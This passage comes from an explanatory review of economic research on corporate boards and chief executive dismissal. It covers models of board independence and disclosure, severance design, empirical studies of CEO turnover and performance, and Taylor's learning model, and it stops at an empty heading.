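Gregor and Michaeli disagree with Adams and Ferreira largely because their models differ in what happens when the board isn't persuaded. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who says nothing usually gets to choose the project. In Gregor and Michaeli's, the project needs the board's approval, so an uninformative report leads to rejection. The conflict with *Biased Boards* has another cause, since the board makes the decision in both models. In *Biased Boards*, the chief executive can lie about a private hint, and a tougher board makes lying more tempting. In Gregor and Michaeli's model, the chief executive chooses the test but can't alter the result. That assumption fits a soil survey by an outside expert better than a forecast that the chief executive's own staff can revise before it reaches the board.

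In later work, Gregor and Michaeli (2024) find that only sufficiently cautious directors can stop a chief executive from collecting information selectively. But when projects are not novel, these directors reject too many good ones. Shareholders do best with either a cautious or a neutral board. Directors have less need to be cautious if they can commit to a decision rule.

### Paying chief executives to reveal bad news

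A friendly board is one way to encourage a chief executive to be honest, and pay is another. In *Biased Boards*, a summary of their model on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu explain that shareholders often do best to use both. Chief executives with a larger stake in the company have less reason to overinvest, so the board can trust them more. In this model, shareholders want a friendly board that pays generously, even though that combination often looks like a sign that the chief executive has too much influence.

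Inderst and Müller (2009), in *CEO Replacement under Private Information*, apply the idea to dismissal. In their model, the chief executive learns privately, after taking the job, how well he or she suits the company. The board needs this information to decide whether to replace the chief executive, who can stay by withholding bad news.

Severance can persuade chief executives to admit that things are going badly, because they gain something by leaving. But it also rewards those who never tried. To keep chief executives working hard, the company must pay successful ones well above what they would get for leaving, which makes all of them more eager to stay. The board therefore has to raise severance and pay for success together, while making staying attractive only to those who expect to succeed.

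Suppose the company should replace any chief executive whose chance of success is below 40%, but only the chief executive knows that chance. If the job pays $3 million plus a $5 million bonus for success, someone with a 40% chance expects $5 million from staying. The board must therefore offer $5 million in severance to persuade everyone below that level to leave. If the job pays only a $10 million bonus for success, the same person expects $4 million, so $4 million in severance is enough. The second contract also pays a chief executive with an 80% chance of success $8 million on average, against $7 million under the first. It therefore costs less in severance and gives a stronger reason to work hard.

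Inderst and Müller find that the best contract in their basic model is an extreme version of this, with no pay for poor results and a large bonus for good ones. In the version published in 2010, they emphasize that making it unattractive for weak chief executives to stay may work better than rewarding them for leaving. Bonuses that start at a set profit also give chief executives a reason to falsify the figures. When the 2009 model allows for this, pay under the best contract rises gradually with results above a threshold, much as it does with stock options.

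Even with the best contract, the board replaces too few chief executives, because each further improvement in its decisions requires more pay. The board may also be tempted to add to the agreed severance when it wants someone to leave. This helps at the time, but chief executives who expect it have less reason to work hard from the start. Vladimirov finds a similar trade-off in *Contract Length and Severance Pay*. A longer contract makes dismissal more expensive, but its severance protection can discourage the chief executive from hiding information or making results look better than they are.

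*Board Independence and CEO Turnover* (Laux 2008) models a chief executive who has private information about his or her own ability, which the board needs when deciding whether to make a replacement. The more active a board is in removing weak chief executives, the more pay the incumbent can demand for revealing that information. A fully independent board can't commit not to renegotiate the contract later, and it ends up more active than shareholders would have chosen at the start, so shareholders do better with a board that is not fully independent. Laux predicts that as boards become more independent, dismissals, severance and stock option grants will all rise.

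Adams and Ferreira also conclude that a board can be too independent, but their reason is that a tough board is told less, whereas Laux's is that it pays too much. They differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what pay can do. Adams and Ferreira assume that contracts can't induce the chief executive to disclose information and that shareholders have already done all they can to align interests through pay, so the only tool left is a friendlier board. If a board can buy the information with severance, it can be tough and still be informed, though shareholders may find the price too high.

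Private information can also lead to too many dismissals, depending on what the chief executive is hiding. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019) describes a model in which some chief executives hide that their project is an easy success, so that they can collect pay meant to reward hard work. Replacing a chief executive after poor results lets the board rely less on such pay, so it may be worth committing to a replacement in advance even though no available candidate is better. Inderst and Müller also find too many dismissals when they reverse their main assumption and give the private information to the board instead of the chief executive.

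## Do more independent boards know enough to act?

Several of the models predict that more independent boards will dismiss more chief executives. Economists can check this using *turnover-performance sensitivity*, which is how much more likely a chief executive is to leave when company performance falls. It is harder to check whether directors had good reasons for a dismissal, because researchers can't observe what the directors knew when they voted.

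### Outsiders and poor performance

*Outside directors and CEO turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) compared boards with more than 60% outside directors to boards with less than 40%. Poor performance raised the probability of a chief executive's departure more when outsiders dominated the board.

That comparison can't show that the outsiders made the difference, because companies and directors choose each other. Guo and Masulis (2015) point out in *Board Structure and Monitoring* that directors who care about their reputations may prefer to join boards that already supervise management closely. Strict boards would then attract independent directors, and the same correlation would appear even if independence had no effect. They tried to solve this problem by studying a change in US stock exchange rules.

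The chief executive's record can also shape the board. *CEO-Board Dynamics*, by Graham, Kim and Leary, followed US companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that board independence rises when a new chief executive takes over, then falls the longer he or she stays, especially after good results. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts this pattern. A board with few independent directors may therefore have a chief executive with a long record of success, whom any board would hesitate to dismiss after one bad year. The effect is small, however, and most boards change slowly whoever is in charge.

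Adams and Ferreira (2009), in *Strong managers, weak boards?*, found that board independence first falls and then rises with the chief executive's tenure and share ownership. A study that assumes a straight-line relationship could miss this pattern.

Two other studies went beyond a simple comparison. According to Guo and Masulis, Dahya and co-authors (2002) found that British companies became more responsive to poor performance after adopting the Cadbury Commission's recommendations on boards. But companies could decline to adopt them if they explained why, so those that changed had largely chosen to. Knyazeva and co-authors (2013) instead used the number of potential directors living near each company, which affects how easily it can recruit independent ones. They found that board independence made chief executive turnover more sensitive to company performance and improved that performance.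 They left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit from further away, and had to assume that a large local supply of experienced executives helps a company only through its board.

### When independence became compulsory

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted rules requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The rules also required fully independent committees for audit, executive pay and director nominations. Companies had to comply by 2004 or 2005.

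Guo and Masulis studied 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. In 2001, 25% of them lacked a majority of independent directors and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee. The study compares how turnover-performance sensitivity changed at these companies with how it changed at companies that already complied. This comparison would cancel out any trend common to both groups, such as all boards becoming stricter because of the accounting scandals of the time.

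Guo and Masulis used news reports to identify 442 *forced turnovers* at the companies, meaning departures that researchers classify as dismissals. These included chief executives under 60 who left without a reported reason such as illness or another job. The main analysis excluded dismissals for breaking the law or company rules, so it covers dismissals for poor performance and leaves out most cases in which a board acted on misconduct.

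Suppose a company's annual share return falls from 23 percentage points above the market to 20 points below it. Before the rules, a fall of that size raised the probability of a forced turnover by 1.5 percentage points at companies without a majority of independent directors. After the rules, this effect grew by 2.4 points more at those companies than at companies that had already complied. When performance is measured by operating profit instead of share returns, the corresponding figures are 0.4 and 2.0 points.

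The independence of the nominating committee mattered about as much. The same fall in share return raised the probability of a forced turnover by 1.7 points before companies had to make the committee independent, and by 2 points more than that afterwards. This increase also appeared at companies that already had a majority of independent directors, and it was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Directors may find it easier to dismiss a chief executive who has no say in whether they keep their seats.

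Companies choose their own boards, and this design accounts for that better than the earlier studies did, because the exchanges decided which companies had to change. But companies had chosen their boards before the rules arrived, and those that fell short of the rules were on average smaller, faster-growing and more volatile. Guo and Masulis matched companies by industry and by how likely they were to fall short, and allowed for permanent differences between them. They can't rule out that the companies that fell short would have become stricter without the rules.

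Two further results make a general move towards strictness a less likely explanation. Companies furthest from having an independent board changed the most. The rules on audit and pay committees had no significant effect, but a general move towards strictness should have produced one. The findings apply most directly to companies that had avoided independent boards until the exchanges required them.

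Formal independence also does little if directors lack time. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, define a busy board as one on which most outside directors hold three or more directorships. Independent but busy boards were no more responsive to poor performance than boards dominated by insiders. This is a correlation, since companies also choose whether to appoint busy directors. But share prices rose when busy outside directors left, which suggests that investors expected an improvement.

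### Dismissing more people and dismissing the right people

All these studies measure how boards respond to public results, such as a fall in the share price, which directors can see without private knowledge of the company. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, independent directors dismiss chief executives more readily because they are more willing to investigate, which makes an untested replacement more attractive. But Guo and Masulis note that the model makes the same prediction if independent directors simply place less value on keeping the incumbent.

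The option calculation used earlier shows why the difference matters. A board whose information reveals a quarter of the variance in ability dismisses 16% of its chief executives when dismissal costs 0.5σ. Two different changes would raise this to 31%:

- **Dismissal becomes half as costly,** perhaps because new directors don't mind the confrontation, but the board learns nothing more. About a quarter of the chief executives it dismisses are better than average.
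- **The board learns everything,** but dismissal costs as much as before. Every chief executive it dismisses is at least half a standard deviation below average.

The usual statistic, the link between published results and dismissals, can make a less informed board look better. If a board's only information is the company's published results, it dismisses every chief executive whose results are one standard deviation below average and none whose results are one standard deviation above. A fully informed board dismisses only 50% of the first group, because it can tell bad luck from bad management, and 12% of the second. A close link may therefore mean that the directors have little other information.

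Researchers could judge the quality of dismissals by whether companies do better afterwards. This test draws on a different set of studies, on independent directors' overall effect on company performance.

### Companies that are hard for outsiders to understand

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, also used the new regulations, but measured company performance rather than dismissals. They found that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened it at companies where information was hard to get.

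Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, describes how Duchin and colleagues compared the performance of listed companies in 2000 and 2005, before and after the main reforms. To isolate board changes that regulation had forced, they relied mainly on whether a company's audit committee had fallen short of the new rules. They ranked a company as harder to understand if fewer financial analysts followed it, if those analysts disagreed more about its earnings, or if their average forecast was further from its actual earnings.

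On average, adding independent directors had no statistically significant effect. The average hid opposite effects at the two ends of the ranking:

| Effect of a 10% increase in the share of independent directors | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the replacement cost of assets) | +8.1% | −15.8% |
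| Annual share return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues gives a simple model of why this might happen. A chief executive who enjoys having insiders in control will sometimes keep outsiders off the board even when they would be useful. Forcing such a company to add outsiders raises its value. But where outsiders have difficulty getting information about the company, insiders were already the right choice, and requiring more outsiders does harm.

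Companies seem to take into account how hard it is for outside directors to get information, but only slightly. Tung reports one estimate that the share of independent directors is 2.7% lower at the companies that are hardest to understand than at the easiest. This difference doesn't show that companies choose their boards well, because in the model even a self-serving chief executive admits fewer outsiders to the board when information is harder to get.

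The study's main weakness is its measure of information. Tung notes that directors can see far more than analysts, so a company that puzzles analysts may be clear to its board. Managers also influence the forecasts through the guidance they give analysts. The rules may have determined which companies changed their boards, but how hard a company was to understand did not depend on them.

The results fit the friendly-board theory, in which chief executives tell tougher boards less, but there is another possible explanation. Independent directors could do harm at complicated companies because they understand less than the insiders they replace, even if the chief executive tells them everything. The theory also gives directors' advice an important role, yet when Duchin and colleagues included directors' expertise as a control, it had no significant effect on performance. Tung takes this as a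 sign that independent directors matter more as monitors than as advisers.

Dismissals can't explain effects this large. Guo and Masulis found that, among the third of companies with the worst share returns, the annual dismissal rate rose 5.8 percentage points more at companies that had lacked an independent majority than at those that already had one. Across all the affected companies, that is about two extra dismissals a year for every 100 companies, or ten in five years. Each of those ten would have to raise its company's return on assets by 13 percentage points to raise the average across the 100 companies by 1.3 points. Either most of the gains and losses come from other decisions, or the estimates are too large.

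The same arithmetic makes average performance a poor measure of the quality of dismissals. Even if all ten were excellent decisions, they would hardly change the average for 100 companies. The evidence from the reforms, including the finding of no average effect, therefore doesn't show whether independent boards dismissed the right people.

### What directors' share trades suggest they know

Directors often buy and sell shares in the companies they oversee, and they should make unusual profits if they know something that other investors don't. In *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, Ravina and Sapienza used these profits to estimate how much independent directors know compared with executives. Their data cover about 528,000 trades at 10,654 US companies between 1986 and 2003.

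Shares that executives bought beat the market by an average of 12.1% over the next 180 trading days. Purchases by independent directors of the same companies did only about 2.1 percentage points worse. Comparing within companies matters because the gap might otherwise only reflect which companies have more independent directors. A comparison of trades across companies, allowing for their size and the traders' holdings, found a gap of 5.0 points.

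Directors on the audit committee earned about 1.9 points more than other independent directors. This may be because they deal directly with the external auditor, which gives them a source of information outside management. It may also be because companies put their best-informed directors on the committee.

The gap between executives and independent directors was widest at companies that gave shareholders the fewest rights. Executives there beat the market by 21%. At companies with the strongest shareholder rights, executives' gains were close to zero and the gap disappeared. Independent directors seem to be furthest behind executives at the companies where shareholders most need a board that can keep executives in check.

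Purchases mostly show what directors know when the company is about to do well. Sales are harder to interpret, since people also sell to spread their risks or because they need the money, and on average neither group beat the market when selling. Ravina and Sapienza therefore looked at sales before sharp falls in the share price and around restatements, in which companies correct their past accounts. Both groups beat the market on these sales.

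This is good evidence that independent directors know more than ordinary investors, but weaker evidence that they know enough to judge the chief executive. Directors normally see results before the public does, so they can know more than investors and still know less than the people who prepared the figures. A director can also predict a rise in the share price without knowing whether someone else would run the company better. The study covers only directors who trade, about half of them in a given year. Insider trading law may also discourage executives from using their most valuable information, in which case the difference between their trading profits and the directors' understates how much more they know.

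### Do monitors hear less from the chief executive?

Renée Adams, one of the two economists behind the friendly-board model, tested it by asking directors about their work. For *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (2009), she sent a survey to all 1,372 non-executive directors living in Sweden who served on the boards of its listed companies in 2005, and 502 (36.6%) replied. Directors rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6.

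Directors gave an average score of 4.8 to the statement that management had provided sufficient information for a recent strategic decision, and 4.0 to the statement that the chief executive often asked for their advice. They agreed less, at 2.5, that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy.

Directors whom the chief executive often consulted were more likely to feel well informed. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt slightly less informed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference may have been larger among directors whose main jobs were in the company's industry, though the evidence for this was weak. These directors may be better at noticing what management has left out.

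The evidence on discussion was clearer. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors were less likely to voice their views and more likely to feel that management placed little value on their contributions. In a separate survey, the 126 chief executives who replied valued directors' contributions less when they thought the board spent most of its time evaluating management.

Adams concludes that boards that only monitor may not be engaged enough to be effective. That fits the friendly-board model, but the survey can't show whether chief executives talk less to directors because they monitor, or whether directors whom the chief executive ignores turn to monitoring because they have little else to do. Adams found similar results after adjusting for differences between directors who replied and those who didn't, but this doesn't account for how directors came to have their roles.

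Nor does a high score for information rule out successful concealment, since directors can't report the absence of something they have never heard of.

### Friends on the board

Tung describes a study by Hwang and Kim (2009) that used directors' backgrounds to identify friendly boards at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. Hwang and Kim looked for ties between directors and chief executives, such as having attended the same university at about the same time, both having served in the military, or coming from the same region. They counted a formally independent director with two or more such ties as socially dependent.

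Chief executives' total pay averaged $12.8 million in the sample, but it was on average $3.3 million lower where most of the board was both formally and socially independent. Formal independence alone made no significant difference to pay. Socially dependent boards were also 3.7% less likely to replace their chief executives. They seemed to respond less to poor performance too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

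Hwang and Kim found that the extra pay chief executives received under friendly boards was associated with worse operating results later. This suggests weak monitoring more than the other possible explanation, that complicated companies want friendly boards for their advice and pay their chief executives more because the job is hard.

Evidence from acquisitions gives more support to the friendly-board model, which expects trust to be most valuable when a company particularly needs advice. Adams reports that Schmidt (2008) found higher returns from takeovers when directors had social ties to the chief executive and the company had such a need, for example because it was buying a business in another industry.

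In *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied boards on which most independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees, and so had heavy monitoring duties. These boards linked dismissal more closely to performance, and their companies had lower excess pay and manipulated earnings less. But their directors gave weaker strategic advice, and the companies did worse in acquisitions.

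Companies choose both their directors' social ties and their committee assignments, so neither acquisition study isolates cause and effect as well as a study of a compulsory rule could. A company with a history of bad decisions, for example, might give its directors more monitoring work and go on making bad acquisitions. Neither study has data on what the chief executive told the board, so poor advice could result from the chief executive's silence or from directors spending their limited hours on other things. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* raises the possibility that more independent boards are more willing to question managers but have fewer chances to do so, because their members spend more time on committees that managers can't join.

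## How closely does dismissal follow poor performance?

Independent boards respond more strongly to poor results than other boards do, but this difference doesn't show how strongly boards respond in general. That is hard to measure because companies rarely disclose which departures were dismissals.

### How researchers decide that a departure was forced

US companies don't have to reveal why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. The Israeli company publicly thanked a chief executive whom its directors wanted to replace, so its announcement would have misled anyone who relied on it.

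Most researchers therefore use a set of rules that the economist Robert Parrino published in 1997. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) apply them in three steps:

1. A departure counts as forced if the press reports a firing, an ouster, or an exit under pressure or over policy differences.
2. If the chief executive is under 60, it also counts as forced when the stated reason is not death, poor health or another job, or when he or she retires with less than six months' notice.
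3. Researchers move a case from step 2 back to "voluntary" if the press convincingly explains it by reasons unrelated to the company, or if the chief executive stays on as chair or becomes chair.

Under these rules, a chief executive who retires at 59 after three bad years, with four months' notice, normally counts as dismissed. At 60, the same exit would count as voluntary unless the press had reported that the executive was forced out.

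Mistakes in this step can bias the findings in either direction. Missed dismissals of older chief executives make boards look more lenient than they are. Departures wrongly counted as forced weaken the measured link with performance, because they are unrelated to the company's results. But journalists may be quicker to suspect a dismissal when the share price has fallen, which would exaggerate the link.

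Many dismissals seem to be recorded as voluntary departures. Jenter and Lewellen found that the rate of "voluntary" departures is 6.8% a year among the best-performing 5% of companies and 13.7% among the worst-performing 5%. Some chief executives may give up after bad results, but pressure from the board very likely played a part in at least some of the extra departures.

### The early estimates

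Warner, Watts and Wruck reported in 1988 that companies with low share returns were more likely to replace their chief executive, president or chair. They classified 20% of chief executive departures as forced. In 2001, Huson, Parrino and Starks put the share at 13%. In these and similar studies, chief executives at the worst-performing tenth of companies were only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to be forced out in a given year than those at the best-performing tenth.

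Some economists concluded that the risk of dismissal gave chief executives little reason to perform well. Others, including Weisbach and later Taylor, thought the small number of dismissals might reflect *entrenchment*, in which chief executives can keep their jobs even when shareholders would gain from replacing them.

### Rising turnover after 1997

Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, avoided most of the classification problem by counting all departures at Fortune 500 companies from 1992 to 2005. They separated internal turnover, meaning departures at continuing companies, from departures caused by takeovers and bankruptcies. Internal turnover rose from 10.3% a year in 1992–1997 to 12.8% in 1998–2005. Total turnover rose from 12.7% to 16.5%, and the later rate implies an average of about six years in the job.

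They also split each company's share return into three parts. Suppose an airline's shares fall 30% in a year when the stock market falls 10% and the typical airline falls 25%. The market accounts for 10 points of the fall, the industry's weakness for another 15, and the company's own weakness for the last 5. From 1998 to 2005, all three parts predicted internal turnover:

| Part of the share return | Size of a one-standard-deviation fall | Increase in the chance that the chief executive leaves that year |
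|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 18 points | 2.9 points |
| Industry, compared with the market | 22.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Company, compared with its industry | 38 points | 3.5 points |

In an average year of that period, about 13% of chief executives left without a takeover or bankruptcy. The estimate for the company's own performance implies that about 9% would leave in a year when the company's shares beat the industry by 38 points, and about 16% in a year when they trailed it by as much. When Kaplan and Minton also include the previous year's returns, the probability of leaving is 7.5% after two such good years and 18.1% after two such bad ones, so about 82% of chief executives keep their jobs for the year even after two bad years.

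The link between poor performance and chief executives' departures was much weaker before 1998, and the stock market's return had no significant effect in those years. Kaplan and Minton found that departures classified as unforced also became more common after poor performance, which suggests that many were not voluntary. Company rules that protect managers from shareholders did not appreciably change the link. Takeovers and bankruptcies together removed about 3% of chief executives a year, and departures through takeovers did not depend on earlier share returns.

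A closer link between results and turnover gives chief executives more reason to work hard, but also to falsify the results. Kaplan and Minton suggest that shorter tenures, higher pay and a closer link between turnover and share prices may have encouraged chief executives to manipulate earnings.

### Dismissals for bad luck

A chief executive has little influence over the stock market or the performance of a whole industry. An oil company's profits fall when the price of oil falls, whoever runs it. In the simple learning models, a board should therefore subtract the performance of comparable companies from its own company's before judging the chief executive. Directors can do this without the chief executive's help, because competitors' share prices are public.

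Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found that boards largely discounted industry and market downturns when deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) reached a different conclusion with newer and more extensive data, covering 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures at 3,042 companies between 1993 and 2009. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability of a forced departure. Poor market returns also raised it, though by less. In an earlier version of the paper, a fall in industry performance from the 75th percentile to the 25th raised the probability by about 50%, even after allowing for the company's own performance.

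By the option calculation, a board that ignores industry returns, which are public, could lose about half the value of its right to dismiss. Suppose a company's results reveal a quarter of the variance in ability once the board has subtracted the industry's return. If the variance of industry returns is twice the variance of ability, a board that doesn't subtract them learns only a sixth. With a dismissal cost of 0.5σ, the value of the right then falls from 0.042σ to about 0.022σ.

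But boards may have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive in a slump. Kaplan and Minton argue that a downturn can change what a company needs, so that someone who was good at expanding it may be the wrong person to cut its costs. A slump might also expose weaknesses that a boom had hidden. In either case the board could learn something useful about the chief executive from the industry's return, and excluding it, as the simple model does, would be a mistake.

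Jenter and Kanaan suggested in a 2010 draft that boards systematically misjudge who deserves credit or blame. Fisman and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, propose that such errors may arise when shareholders heavily influence the decision. Angry investors may want a dismissal after heavy losses, whatever caused them, and directors may give in even when they know it is a mistake.

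The evidence for the industry effect is also weaker than the evidence that boards respond to their own company's results. The industry effect shrinks or disappears under many reasonable statistical models, while the link between dismissal and the company's own performance is consistently strong.

### Counting departures that good results would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen call a departure *performance-induced* if it would not have happened had performance been good, whether the board or the chief executive made the decision. They don't try to decide which departures were forced. Their definition includes a chief executive who resigns after bad results, but not one whom the board dismisses over a personal scandal unrelated to the company's performance.

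Jenter and Lewellen treat the rate of departures at very successful companies as the rate that would have occurred anyway. Researchers estimate deaths from a heat wave in a similar way. They cannot identify every death that the heat caused, but they can compare the total with the number expected in ordinary weather.

A study of 2,727 chief executive departures from 1993 to 2011 covered large and medium-sized US companies, along with some smaller ones. It ranked companies by their share returns over three years, compared with their industries and adjusted for volatility. Each year, 18.7% of chief executives left in the worst-performing tenth of companies, compared with 7.7% in the best-performing tenth.

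The difference is 11 percentage points, but it needs a small correction because some chief executives would have left for both reasons in the same year. If the two causes are independent, then

performance-induced rate = (total rate − other rate) / (1 − other rate)

For the worst tenth, this gives a performance-induced rate of (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12%. The average across all companies is 4.4% a year. Since 11.7% of chief executives leave each year, 38% of departures are performance-induced.

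That figure is probably too low, because even in the best-performing tenth, some departures might not have happened if performance had been better. Jenter and Lewellen therefore also fitted a model with two causes of departure, one unaffected by performance and one whose probability falls smoothly towards zero as performance improves. This model attributes 55% of departures to performance. It needs no arbitrary cutoff, but its estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve and become unstable in small samples.

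| Measure | Average annual rate | Annual rate among the worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced, under Parrino's rules | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Performance-induced, compared with the best tenth | 4.4% | about 12% |
| Performance-induced, model with two causes | 6.4% | 13.3% |

Both estimates may still be too low, because directors judge performance by more than share returns, and because a share price can rise when investors expect the board to replace the chief executive, which hides part of the poor performance that led to the decision. But a performance-induced departure is not necessarily a dismissal, so 38% to 55% can't be read as the share of chief executives whom boards removed for poor results.

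Under Parrino's rules, the forced departure rate falls from 4.6% in the second year of tenure to 1.0% after 17 years or more, which earlier researchers took as a sign of growing entrenchment. Under the new measure, the performance-induced departure rate falls only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Much of the steeper decline under Parrino's rules comes from the age rule, because long-serving chief executives are usually older. The rules also seem to miss many departures of founders, whom boards rarely dismiss openly.

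### How quickly boards seem to learn

The option calculation uses a simple *Bayesian learning model*, in which a board revises its opinion of the chief executive as evidence arrives. Economists who extend such a model over many years usually assume that the chief executive's ability never changes. Under that assumption, a result from nine years ago is as informative as one from last year, and each new result changes the board's opinion less as the record grows.

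If the first year's results reveal a quarter of the variance in chief executives' ability, a board that sees results 10 points worse than it expected that year lowers its estimate of the chief executive by 2.5 points. An equally disappointing tenth year lowers the estimate by only about 0.8 points, because the board also has nine earlier years of results to consider.

Jenter and Lewellen found that performance from three years ago has about a third as much influence on chief executives' departures as last year's performance, and performance from four or more years ago has almost none. Boards' response to new results doesn't clearly weaken during a chief executive's first ten years. The pattern is similar for departures classified as forced under Parrino's rules.

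If ability never changes, this means that boards learn remarkably slowly. They could be learning quickly only if the chief executive's skills or the company's needs keep changing. If such a change doubled the variance of the board's opinion between one year and the next, for example, last year's results would deserve only half the weight of this year's. To match the evidence, the changes would have to cancel out most of what the board learns. A company's needs might change that much during a crisis or a merger, but it is harder to believe that they do so every year at most companies.

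Boards may also concentrate on recent results to motivate chief executives, not just to learn about them. A chief executive who could rely on an excellent record from five years ago would have less reason to keep working hard. Jenter and Lewellen leave open whether a model based on such incentives could match the timing and number of departures.

Directors' private impressions could explain part of the pattern. If a chief executive survives a terrible year, the directors have probably seen something encouraging that researchers can't observe. Old results then look less important in the data than they were to the board. But good private information should also help directors settle their opinion sooner, so that each new share return matters less to them. Jenter and Lewellen found little sign of such a decline during a chief executive's first ten years in office.

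One possible explanation is that directors learn little more about the chief executive from a decade of meetings and board papers than they could from the share price. The data would look the same if directors learned a great deal but the chief executive's suitability kept changing.

### How boards respond to misconduct

Jenter and Lewellen also examined 412 chief executives who were in office when their company's misconduct ended, before it was revealed. The misconduct included falsifying accounts and backdating stock options to make them more valuable. In the five years starting with the year the misconduct ended, these chief executives left at a rate of 21% a year, compared with 12% at other times.

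After allowing for share returns, misconduct raised the probability of a performance-induced departure from about 6% to 16% a year. It had no significant effect on departures unrelated to performance, so it did not detectably increase turnover at companies that were doing very well. Jenter and Lewellen infer that boards seem willing to forgive misconduct if performance is good enough. However, departures after misconduct typically followed three years of very poor returns, so the data probably include few successful companies with such scandals.

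### Turnover in 2025 and 2026

Chief executive turnover at large US companies rose in 2025 and was less closely tied to performance than in 2024. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, reported in *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* that 14% of S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns changed their chief executive, compared with 12% of the rest. The 2024 rates were 18% and 7%, according to a summary of the same research in OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025*.

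One year's figures are weak evidence that boards have stopped responding to performance. The bottom quarter contains about 125 companies, so the fall from 18% to 14% represents about five chief executives. The Conference Board attributes many of the 2025 changes to strategy and long-term succession planning rather than to recent results.

The share of departures that count as forced still depends heavily on who classifies them. In *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, the research service exechange (2025) used its own scoring model and rated 39.8% of departures as forced, about twice the share in most academic studies. Its figure for 2017 was 18.7%, so either dismissals have become much more common or the public signs that its model measures have changed.

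CEO turnover slowed in the first half of 2026. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley and Combe, 2026), from the executive search firm Russell Reynolds, counted 30 departures at S&P 500 companies, down from 36 a year earlier. It counted 101 across the large companies it tracks worldwide, the fewest in any first half in nine years of records. *June CEO exits ease to 138*, from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (2026), reported 920 US departures, down 26% from the first half of 2025. That count also includes hospitals, government bodies and non-profits. Neither count separates dismissals from retirements. O'Kelley and Combe suggest that rising stock markets may have reduced the pressure for change, in which case some chief executives kept their jobs because of market conditions they did not control.

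## Are dismissals rare because chief executives are entrenched or because boards learn slowly?

Under the usual rules for classifying departures, the boards of large US companies dismiss only about 2% to 3% of their chief executives a year. This rate is not necessarily too low, because most chief executives may be good enough to keep, a board may need years to identify the rest, and replacing a chief executive costs money. To judge whether the rate is too low, economists use models to estimate how many chief executives a hypothetical board would dismiss if it cared only about shareholders but knew no more than real boards do. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built the model that most later studies adapt.

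### How Taylor's model works

The model extends the earlier option calculation over many years:

1. A company hires a chief executive whose ability nobody knows. Ability means the profit rate, compared with the industry's, that the company would eventually settle at under that person. It never changes.
2. Each year the board sees the company's profits and an *additional signal*, which stands for everything else that directors learn about the chief executive.
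3. The board revises its estimate of the chief executive's ability.
4. It then either keeps the chief executive or pays to replace him or her with someone of unknown ability.
5. Chief executives who survive eventually leave or retire, and the process starts again.

Profits are a poor guide to ability because a new chief executive changes them slowly. In the model,

this year's profit rate = φ × ability + (1 − φ) × last year's profit rate + luck

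*How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Celentano, 2020) fits a later version of the model to data on US companies from 1998 to 2014 and estimates φ at 0.135. If a new chief executive is one percentage point better than the last, the profit rate rises by only 0.135 points in the first year, while luck typically moves it by about 1.9 points.

The additional signal is therefore important. Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that the signal includes how chief executives spend their time, changes in market share, and new projects that have not yet earned anything.

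The board gives each piece of evidence a weight that depends on its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its error:

change in estimate = (precision of the evidence ÷ total precision) × surprise

By Celentano's estimates, the additional signal is six times as precise as a year's profits. Ten years of profits alone would remove only about 5% of the variance in the board's initial opinion, while ten years of profits and additional signals would remove about 28%. These percentages take into account how precise the board's initial opinion already is.

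The board dismisses the chief executive when

value of a new chief executive − value of keeping this one > cost to shareholders + directors' own cost

An untested successor has one advantage over the incumbent, since the board can keep a good one for years and dismiss a bad one. When a board dismisses a chief executive, shareholders bear the severance, search fees and disruption. Directors face stress, unpaid work and the loss of an ally, and the model treats this personal burden as entrenchment. The less directors care about shareholder value, the more their own discomfort affects the decision. A large estimate of entrenchment could therefore mean that directors strongly dislike dismissing people or that they care little about shareholders' losses.

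### How economists fit it to the data

Researchers can't observe ability, the additional signal or directors' reluctance, so they choose trial values for them, simulate thousands of companies, and adjust the values until the simulated companies resemble real ones. Economists call this the *simulated method of moments*. Taylor used dismissals between 1970 and 2006 at companies on *Forbes*'s annual list of chief executives' pay, and used *Wall Street Journal* reports to classify each departure.

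In *Essays in Empirical Finance*, von Drathen explains which features of the data help to estimate each value in an extended version of the model. Differences in average profits between chief executives show how much ability varies. The fall in profits when a chief executive leaves gives the cost of a dismissal to shareholders, and the frequency of dismissals at each stage of tenure gives the total cost. The timing of early dismissals and how sharply profits fall and recover around a dismissal help to show how quickly boards learn.

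The researcher infers directors' reluctance by subtracting the cost to shareholders from the total cost of a dismissal, so a mistake about anything else in the model can distort the estimate.

### What Taylor found

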